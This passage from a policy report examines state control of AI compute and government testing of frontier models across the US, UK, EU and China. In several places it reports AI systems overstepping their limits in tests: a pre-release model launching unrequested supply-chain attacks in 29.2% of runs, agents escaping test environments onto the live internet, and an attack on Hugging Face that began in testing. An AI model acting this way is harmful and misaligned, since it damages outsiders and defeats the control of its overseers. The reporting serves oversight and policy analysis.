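| Public provision | Buys or subsidises computing time for researchers and start-ups | Britain's Isambard-AI | No, because large developers have their own chips |
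| Ownership | Takes shares in companies, or takes them over | Senator Sanders's 50% stake | Only with enough votes, and the will to use them |

### Export controls

The United States has changed its restrictions on AI chip sales to China several times. The Biden administration tried to extend the controls worldwide with its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, while most other countries would have been limited to about 50,000 H100s each through 2027. China and other countries under American arms embargoes would have remained barred. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of some advanced models.

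Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. But the administration didn't formally repeal the rule until November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, says that in the meantime it was unclear which parts still applied.

Policy on direct sales to China loosened during the same period. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. A rule in January 2026 let officials consider such sales case by case. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* (2026) confirms that the government takes a share but puts it at around 15–20%. This share raises money but does not make models trained on the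 H200 any less dangerous.

By then Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in a third country, such as Malaysia, without any chip entering China. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, released a rule against this, which took effect three days later. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote computing to get around the limits on physical shipments.

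Under the rule, a chip supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. This is about 750 H100s or H200s, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The training run of 32 million GPU-hours from the first section would take nearly five years on 750 chips.

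BIS counts sites that share workloads as one, so a data centre can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work between two buildings. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre also needs separate authorisation to start renting chips to a Chinese company after they arrive. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the supplier reports the sales.

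Enforcement depends on finding out who the customer really is. Suppliers must ask data centres who owns their customers. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that if a data centre won't answer, the government will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. This gives suppliers a strong reason to ask, but a shell company can still give a false answer. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. The same chips can also train a language model, so somebody would have to check what the customer was running.

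Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, shows how hard it is to enforce controls abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed made $12 billion in deals with Nvidia and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a House committee that to his knowledge Megaspeed had not diverted any, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats are also asking whether American officials mishandled the Megaspeed investigation.

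Supporters of export controls can reply that the controls work even though some chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips were about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's, which implies that China had only about 9% of the total at the end of 2025, despite having the world's second-largest economy and many strong AI developers. Its companies would surely have bought more without the controls. If the aim is to keep China behind, making large clusters scarce and expensive may be enough.

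Slowing a rival country's AI industry is not enough to prevent a catastrophe, because a single cluster could cause one. The training run from the first section needs 20,000 chips, or 3% of the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in, so a policy that slows the industry can still let through all the chips that one dangerous project needs.

The frequent reversals are a separate weakness. A company building a data centre in Malaysia has to plan years ahead, but the rules there have changed faster than that. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its November rule, which suggests that the policy is not settled. BIS used an emergency procedure to put the rule into effect before taking public comments, which are due by 19 January. Speed helps when smugglers are looking for gaps, but it makes mistakes more likely. For example, Holland & Knight's *Controls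 In The Cloud* (2026) warns of immediate disruption for Israeli chip designers, who cannot qualify for one of the rule's exemptions. Defenders of controls could answer that Congress can write the main limits into a statute, which a new administration could not drop just by announcing a change.

Export controls are mainly a tool of security and industrial policy, and they do not regulate how American companies train their models. They could improve safety indirectly, by reducing the number of countries where a developer could escape domestic rules or by giving Washington something to offer in negotiations. But controls that convince China it is in a race may also encourage both countries to neglect safety.

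### Licensing large training runs

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, would use access to chips to make developers and governments accept safety rules. He describes four institutions:

1. Domestic regulation requires developers to notify the government before a frontier training run, protect their weights and submit to outside tests. Regulators could later require approval.
2. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, checks that each country's rules meet a common standard. It also promotes research and shares the benefits.
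3. A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, lets countries import advanced chips only if the agency has certified their rules.
4. A partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies carries out frontier training runs in a few very secure facilities.

Licensing of training runs would begin with a duty to notify the government of any planned run above a threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP. Later, the developer would also have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. It would cover the capabilities the developer expects the model to have, how the developer will protect the weights and when it will test the model. Operators of nuclear power plants already write similar documents. If the safety case didn't convince the regulator, the run could not go ahead. A company that refused to cooperate would not be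 allowed to accumulate enough chips for such a run.

This would cover only a few companies. Belfield thinks the extra work would be small, because each of them does a frontier run only once or twice a year and already plans it carefully. Waiting for approval could cost more if the chips sat idle. At $2.35 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost about $1.1 million a day, so a two-month review would cost the developer $68 million, almost as much as the $75 million run itself. A sensible developer would avoid this by applying while it was still preparing the run and using the chips for something else until the answer came.

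The government would also need to detect undeclared training runs. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip answers quickly only if it isn't busy with training. Suppose a company claims that 200,000 of its chips are idle, but is secretly training a model on 20,000 of them. Each puzzle has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a busy chip, so an auditor who sends 22 puzzles has about a 90% chance (1 − 0.9^22) of finding at least one.

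This test has the advantage of revealing nothing about the company's work to the auditor, but the company can say that its chips are busy answering customers' questions. In a shortage, when almost every chip is in use, the auditor would need records that distinguish training from inference. Belfield also suggests usage reports and physical inspections, which would find more but would require the company to reveal more to get the same licence.

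If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today will take an eighth of that in two years, and a developer could then train it without a licence. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time so that it keeps applying only to the largest models, which would let developers train even more capable models without one. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if algorithms improved a great deal or developers could train across many small sites. Even if licensing only works temporarily, it is worth having because it would give governments some time to prepare for a new capability before many people could reproduce it.

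The international part depends on chips being hard to make. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between six and 59 manufacturers. A few governments could therefore deny chips to a country that refused inspection. The nuclear treaty is a mixed precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. But only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than President Kennedy feared in 1963. Defenders of a chip agreement can reasonably argue that it would be worth having even if a few countries stayed out.

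China would be the hardest case. It can make some chips of its own and already can't buy most American ones, so a threat to withhold them is less persuasive. Belfield puts agreements with adversaries at the end of his plan for the allied partnership. China might accept inspection in exchange for chips, or for equal limits on American developers. Washington would then have to be willing to trade away its export controls, and the November rule contains no such offer.

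A licence is the only one of the four instruments designed to stop a dangerous training run whoever is behind it. It is also the least tested, since American developers don't need one.

### Public computers for researchers

Governments also provide computing power themselves, usually because universities and small companies can't afford it. The number of chips involved is small by the industry's standards.

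The United States began a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. Researchers apply to use government supercomputers or services donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, and reviewers choose among the applications. A federal task force had proposed spending $2.6 billion on a full version over six years. The pilot let the government start without that money, but it depends on donations from companies that many academics want to study.

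Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. It would need eight months to complete the example training run if it did nothing else. OpenAI had about 320 times as much computing power at the end of that year. Public provision has also suffered reversals. In August 2024 a new British government cancelled £1.3 billion of planned computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later it promised up to £750 million to build a supercomputer there.

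The European Union shares supercomputers among its members and had chosen sites for 19 "AI factories", which offer computing time and technical help, by October 2025. Start-ups can apply for up to 50,000 GPU-hours through a fast procedure but must compete in a slower one for more. Those 50,000 hours are enough to adapt an existing model but are only 1/640 of what the example training run needs. The European Commission also wants several "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, which could train frontier models if built.

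India mostly pays private companies to provide chips instead of building its own data centres. By late 2025 its government had arranged access to about 38,000 chips, at subsidised rents of less than a dollar an hour. It gave one start-up, Sarvam AI, use of 4,096 H100s for six months to build a model for Indian languages. That is about 18 million GPU-hours, more than half the total for the example run. Private companies run the data centres, but officials still choose who gets the subsidy.

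Free or cheap computing power attracts more applicants than it can serve, so researchers wait for a decision and often get less than they asked for. Supporters of state control would answer that most of these researchers would get nothing in an auction. A government could shorten the queue by letting small projects start at once and reviewing only the large ones, as the EU does.

Public computers can improve safety if governments reserve time on them for people who study how models fail. Britain promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to its new machines. But most public computing programmes are meant to help universities and domestic start-ups, and they give the government no control over OpenAI or Google. A frontier model trained on a public computer would need the same safety checks as one trained on a private computer.

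### Shares and nationalisation

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would make the public a half-owner of the large AI companies through a one-time tax paid in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to the government, leaving its existing owners with half the company. Whenever the company issued more shares, it would have to give the government enough to keep the government's stake at half.

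The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, chips, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10^25 operations. This would cover far more companies than just frontier developers. AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and many of the companies make no profit. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders acknowledged this when he presented the bill, and describes it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

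A seven-member commission would vote the shares and appoint as many directors as the shares allowed. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needed a shareholder majority. The directors would have to promote public safety, worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Under ordinary company law, other shareholders might sue a director who cancelled a profitable model for the public's sake. The bill would protect directors from such lawsuits.

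The commission could make companies safer, but two features of the bill make that less likely. A common owner could ease the race between companies by slowing them all together, but the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in a way that coordinates competitors' conduct. This sensibly protects against price-fixing, but it could also prevent a joint pause. The annual payments would also give every voter a reason to want AI companies to grow. If a cautious decision reduced the value of the fund by a fifth, each person's $1,000 payment would fall to $800.

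The free-market American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* argues that putting the government in the boardroom would create perverse incentives. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* notes that Norway's oil fund, which Sanders cites as a model, may own at most 10% of any company. Sanders would reply that a stake like Norway's would give the public money but leave decisions to executives. He told reporters he wanted to give the public "the ability to stand up and say no".

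The Trump administration prefers smaller stakes. By December 2026 it had acquired shares in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), and Trump had said it was "probably not too late" to buy part of Nvidia. He had not raised the idea with the company, and The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* (2026) says it is unclear how a deal would work. The government got its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 by converting $8.9 billion of support it had already promised, but Nvidia has no equivalent grants to convert.

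If Washington copied the Intel deal, it would have no seat on Nvidia's board and no right to inside information. The stake would not let officials decide who received chips, though they can already influence that through export licences. It would also give the government a financial interest in its own licensing decisions, because each approved sale to China would make its shares more valuable. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) raises this conflict and suggests separating the officials who manage the shares from those who set export policy.

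In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash gives the best answer to such conflicts, which is to put government stakes in a separate fund with limited voting rights and strong barriers against political control. That would probably work, but it would leave the government with too little influence to make anyone train models more safely. A government therefore has to accept the conflict if it wants to govern AI through its shares, or else pursue safety by other means.

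Full nationalisation would remove the other shareholders and their demand for profit. Some people now propose it openly, including Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and Italy's Five Star Movement, which has called for "state-run" AI. Amodei and Altman want more government involvement but have not asked for nationalisation, as Il Foglio notes in *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). If a half share in these companies is worth $7 trillion, buying them outright would cost about twice what the American government spends in a year. The government could take over only the two or three leading laboratories for much less, but it would also need the chips they rent from other companies, and the laboratories' employees could resign and join a competitor abroad.

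The American government has owned a dangerous technology before. From 1946 it had a legal monopoly on the materials for nuclear energy, and in 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors under licence. That monopoly was easier to run than one on AI would be, because nuclear technology had few civilian customers then. If the government took over OpenAI today, it would also become responsible for a product with around a billion users.

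### State direction and private developers in China

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies that choose their own projects, even though China is often cited as a state that allocates computing power centrally. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Alibaba and ByteDance pay for their chips from their own revenue. These companies compete for staff and customers much as American developers do.

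In China, the state mainly influences what computing power developers can buy and where. In 2022 the central government began a programme called "East Data, West Computing", which made eight regions hubs for data centres, partly to use cheap electricity in the west. State funds invest in Chinese chipmakers, and some cities give small companies vouchers for computing time. In 2025 officials also discouraged companies from buying certain Nvidia chips, to create demand for Chinese ones. Developers in China may therefore face restrictions from both the Chinese and US governments, since the US limits which chips they can import.

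China's results have been uneven. Local governments and investors built hundreds of data centres after ChatGPT appeared, and in 2025 MIT Technology Review reported, citing Chinese media, that up to 80% of the new capacity stood unused. Many data centres were in the wrong place or had the wrong equipment for customers' needs. Meanwhile, leading developers were short of good chips, and some rented them abroad or bought them from smugglers. China's defenders could say that some waste is acceptable when a country is building an industry under foreign restrictions, and that spare data centres can take better chips later.

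China's computing programmes are almost entirely industrial policy, meant to produce more AI and more Chinese chips, although Beijing does regulate the models that companies offer to the public. The programmes show that a state can direct an industry without allocating each chip, but not that it can make training safer.

### The danger of giving governments this power

Tabarrok's worry about military AI applies much more strongly to state control than to lighter rules, because a government that can stop everyone else's training runs can also reserve the most capable models for its army or police. A president could also tell a state laboratory to build a model to help him watch his opponents. Private companies can sometimes refuse such requests, but a state laboratory's managers would have to refuse their own employer.

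Governments can also pressure companies they don't own. Nvidia's board removed Jensen Huang in November 2026, then reinstated him less than two weeks later, reportedly after Trump intervened. The US government owned no stake in Nvidia at the time, but it uses export licences to control how much the company can sell abroad. Whether or not the licences influenced the board, they give Nvidia good reason to listen to the president.

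The best defence of state control is that private control also concentrates power. If very capable AI lets a few people dominate everyone else, those people might be the executives of two or three companies, whom voters never chose and can't remove. A government faces elections and courts. Sanders's bill would add further protections by limiting each party to four commissioners, barring the president from firing commissioners just for disagreeing with him, and requiring the commission to publish its votes.

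These protections rely on people knowing what the government is doing, but one of the main arguments for state control was that a state can keep secrets. A laboratory that has to hide its models from foreign spies will also hide them from most voters, journalists and judges. Belfield's allied partnership would reduce the danger, because several governments would be watching and none could easily use the models alone. But the partnership would also give spies more places to look, and countries outside the alliance might regard it as a weapons programme.

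A licensing agency has less power to abuse, because it can refuse a training run but doesn't own any models and can't order a company to build one. Legislators could limit it further by publishing the grounds for refusal and letting developers appeal to a court. Most of the protection would disappear if the government exempted itself, though, and governments often do. The EU's AI Act, for example, doesn't apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a licensing law had the same exemption, the agency couldn't stop an army from training a model recklessly.

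## The case for state evaluation of models

An agency that licenses training runs needs to know what the resulting models can do. It could rely on private evaluators, but a developer that chooses and pays its evaluator has some influence over the results. Supporters of state evaluation prefer that public employees run the tests.

### Why a public body might test better

Taxpayers fund a government laboratory whether or not a developer likes its report, so the laboratory has no client to lose. That removes one reason to be lenient but doesn't give it a reason to be thorough. In Bova and colleagues' model, a regulator that receives a flat payment does best by skimping on tests, and a public laboratory with a fixed budget is in much the same position. Its scientists may care about the work, and legislators can question its director, but someone should still repeat a sample of its tests, as the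 back-checkers did in Gujarat.

Public employees can also use classified information. If a model explains how to make part of a nuclear weapon, a government weapons scientist could tell whether the explanation would work, while an evaluator who knows only the published physics may not be able to. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. But governments could give clearances to a few private evaluators, so the need for classified knowledge is a better reason for officials to take part in testing than for them to do all of it.

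A third advantage is that a legislature can give a public body the power to demand documents and models from a developer, while a private evaluator usually gets only what its contract allows. But neither Britain nor the United States has passed such a law.

Finally, a state can pay for findings that many people need but nobody would buy alone. Suppose a test for dangerous chemistry advice costs $3 million to build and is worth $500,000 to each of 20 developers, hospitals and foreign governments. The test is worth $10 million to them together, but each would rather wait for somebody else to pay. A government can build the test and give everyone the results.

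The American government's testing centre has done something similar with Scale AI, a company that sells data and tests to AI developers. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. Even when a model identified a question as potentially dangerous, it usually answered. Scale's policy chief said that governments need tests which models have never seen, because models become too well adapted to widely distributed ones. A public body can therefore publish the scores, but it has to keep most of the questions secret.

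### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test frontier models for the government. It relies on agreements with developers, who decide whether to hand over a model before release and which safeguards to remove for testing. The institute publishes many of its findings but can't stop a release.

One of its 2026 evaluations tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, in a full simulation, so no real company was at risk. OpenAI's filters for hacking requests were off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack (tampering with software that the victim gets from someone else) against targets outside the scope of its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's September report on the tests.

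These rates depend on how much incentive the simulation gave the models to go out of bounds, so they don't show how often Astra would attack anyone in ordinary use. The comparison with its predecessor is more informative, and it shows that Astra went out of bounds more than four times as often. An ordinary customer could not have discovered this, because the public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests.

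The institute also studies questions that developers have little reason to pay for. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports work by the institute and the University of Oxford comparing AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading people to donate differs from changing how they vote, but donations are a better measure of persuasion than asking people whether they found an argument convincing. A company might pay for such a study to improve its advertising, but would probably be less willing to publish it as a warning.

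### The American centre and the secret benchmark

The American counterpart is part of the Commerce Department. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and this autumn it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre evaluates advanced models by agreement with developers and works on voluntary standards. Like the British institute, it has no power to block a release.

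An executive order of 2 June 2026 gave part of the work to the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and codes. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm briefing, explains that the NSA runs classified benchmarks of hacking ability. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks for up to 30 days' access before the developer shares the model with "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is far longer than the week or so that outside testers had with Anthropic's models in 2025. But participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using the framework as a mandatory licence.

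According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the order was a scaled-back version of a draft that Trump rejected hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns.

The government has since used more power than the order gives it. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer. A CNBC story, reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cites two people who said the administration was choosing which companies could use the latest models. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases. If the two people are right, developers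 face something close to licensing, without published criteria or a clear way to appeal.

The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) adds that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The government has good reason to hide test questions, since a developer could train its model to pass them, but this doesn't justify hiding the timetable, the grounds for a decision or the qualifications of a trusted partner.

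The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch an error. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money, and many of their staff already have security clearances. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. This would add a check like the one in Gujarat without making the tests public.

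### Bills that would make testing compulsory

No law passed between October and early December 2026 changed the centre's mandate, but several bills would. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies asked for binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of the bills, and MeriTalk describes a fourth, which Gottheimer introduced with a Republican on 10 November.

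| Bill | Who would test | Power over release |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before release. |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards. |
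| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Release would generally depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. |

The SAFE AI Act would change the centre most. Government evaluators would test models before developers used them internally as well as before release. This matters because agents have already escaped from tests of unreleased models. The centre could also limit how fast a developer's models improved and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

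Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If frontier training compute keeps doubling every six months, it will grow eightfold in that time. The centre would need some of those months to hire staff, but a developer could release several generations of models before the evaluators started work.

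Gottheimer's bill would give the NSA 30 days to test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The NSA could extend this by another 30 days. If it missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This would protect developers from officials who are afraid to decide, but it also means that Congress could make the law ineffective by giving the NSA too few testers.

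The bills are unlikely to become law for now. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. By early December the SAFE AI Act had one Republican sponsor.

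### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can compel developers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3% is $600 million, or 200 times the largest fine in Illinois. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that it could recall a model in extreme cases.

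So far the Office has mainly asked questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that in late August it sent two sets of formal requests for information. One asked developers about security, independent outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, and mostly concerned copyright. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the Office can evaluate the model itself. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the Office has also opened complaint and whistleblower channels. These could help it learn about problems that a developer leaves out of its answers.

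*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an October AFP report in The New Indian Express, calls these requests a preliminary step. Regnier said the requests had already forced companies to give regulators information, but he declined to say what, so outsiders can't judge whether regulators learned anything important.

The same report describes a dispute over which incidents the law covers. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the Office. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the AI Act, say the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development. Regnier replies that the Commission can enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market.

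The attack on Hugging Face began during a test with an unreleased OpenAI model. A developer might have no duty under the Act to report such an attack if the lawmakers are right. If the Commission is right, the duty could depend on whether the attack affected European businesses, which the developer may not know in the first few days. It would be much simpler to require a report whenever an agent gets into an outsider's computers, whatever the developer was doing at the time.

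American legislators risk creating the same gap. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down dangerous systems and require companies to report incidents within 15 days. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". It might therefore not have covered the Hugging Face attack, even though its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed its own part in that attack.

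### China's assessments before release

Since August 2023, China has required security assessments of generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most public chatbots. The developer assesses its own service and files the assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, whose local offices also run tests. A company can't lawfully offer such a service to the public until it has registered. The regulator publishes the names of registered services but not their test results.

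A 2024 technical standard lists the 31 risks that the assessments examine, in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. A developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. It tests the model on a sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate sample of questions that it should refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of a third sample, of questions that it should answer, so a developer can't pass with a chatbot that refuses everything.

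These assessments show that a government can test hundreds of services before release without stopping an industry from growing. But most of the standard is about what a chatbot says, so a model could score perfectly and still be able to break into a computer network. Its political questions are also the kind Cochrane feared an American agency would ask.

China's rules also cover only services for the public, so a company could train and use a dangerous model internally without this assessment.

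| Body | Is access voluntary? | Can it block a release? | Does it publish results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | Often |
| US centre and NSA | Yes, in law | Not by law, though officials have reportedly controlled early access | The centre has stopped publishing its safety reports, and the NSA's benchmarks are classified. |
| EU AI Office | No | Yes | It has given no details of companies' answers. |
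| Cyberspace Administration of China | No, for public services within the rules | Yes | It publishes only the names of registered services. |

### Depending on developers

Public funding gives the British and American bodies less independence than it first seems to. They don't need developers as repeat customers, but they still depend on them for continued access to models. If the UK institute embarrasses a developer, the developer can give it less time with the next model or no access at all, as it can with METR.

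Supporters can reply that developers have other reasons to cooperate, since they want government contracts and a refusal would look bad after the accidents of 2026. These reasons are probably enough for the largest companies in a year of heavy publicity. They would be less effective with a developer that had already decided to hide something, and that developer's model most needs testing.

Legal powers solve much, but not all, of this problem. AFP reports that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos following American export control orders, and an EU official admitted that the problem could recur. The Commission can threaten to keep a model out of Europe, but that threat is weak if the developer doesn't yet plan to sell the model there.

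### Money and staff

A public evaluator also has to recruit from the same small group of experts as the developers it tests. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If each employee costs $250,000 including benefits and office space, the budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. The AI Office as a whole has about 125, and Benifei says it needs more.

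Governments could fix this if they wanted to. The British budget is roughly $80 million a year, only slightly more than the $75 million training run described earlier. OpenAI itself has asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. Public laboratories will rarely match a frontier developer's salaries, but some good scientists will accept lower pay to work on tests that no company would let them publish. They are less likely to do so if the government also stops them from publishing.

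### Political control

That has happened in the United States. AP reports that the centre stopped publishing its safety research and that in August Congress began asking why. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent head since. Two former officials told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites an October report that three senior officials would move there.

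Critics fear that the White House will alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) notes that the president regards AI as an engine of the American stock market, and this gives him a motive. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department prompted the move.

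Both sides could be right, since an evaluator with no access to the president may find a serious danger and fail to get anyone to act on it, while one that works for him may learn not to bring bad news. The publishing halt is the more worrying sign, because better coordination doesn't require it. Congress could protect the centre by giving its director a fixed term and requiring the centre to publish at least a summary of each evaluation by a set date. Officials could still withhold details that would help an attacker, but they would have to disclose that the evaluation took place.

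Private evaluators also give some protection against a government that suppresses its own test results, because if several organisations test the same model, it can't easily suppress everyone else's. This is a good reason to keep outside evaluators even where the state has the best testers.

### When a government test escapes

Public bodies can also lose control of the agents they test. In July 2026, agents in some of the UK institute's runs acted on the live internet without authorisation. Private testers had made similar mistakes, so the case for state evaluation can't depend on officials being naturally more careful.

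A public body has less reason to rush than a private tester, because no faster competitor can take its work. But it may still hurry if a developer gives it only a few days with a model before release, so adequate access matters for safety as well as accuracy. It should also follow the same containment rules a government would impose on private testers.

When state evaluation fails, a separate body should investigate. A government that runs the tests, writes the safety rules and investigates its own failures has a reason to play down its mistakes. Britain avoids this conflict of interest in aviation by having the Air Accidents Investigation Branch, which is separate from the safety regulator, investigate crashes.

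## Do regulators know enough to direct AI development?

A government can have the power to stop AI training runs without knowing which ones to stop. Some opponents of regulation think no government will ever know enough. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the law and economics research centre ICLE, argues that neither federal nor state regulators have the knowledge to decide what AI should become. The Adam Smith Institute's *We can't regulate if we don't know* adds that AI developers can't yet tell what people will want it for, so officials are even less likely to know. Both arguments draw on the tradition of Friedrich Hayek, who made a narrower claim.

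### What Hayek argued

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek disputed the view of economists such as Oskar Lange that a planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. He argued that the board would never have the necessary facts, because much of the knowledge an economy uses concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty steamers. A modern equivalent is a manager at a cloud company who knows that a customer will finish early on Thursday and leave 500 chips free for the weekend.

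This knowledge is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. Some of it is also hard to write down. Hayek said in the essay that it couldn't enter into statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality. For example, a table listing 10,000 H100s may not show that half of them have slow network connections.

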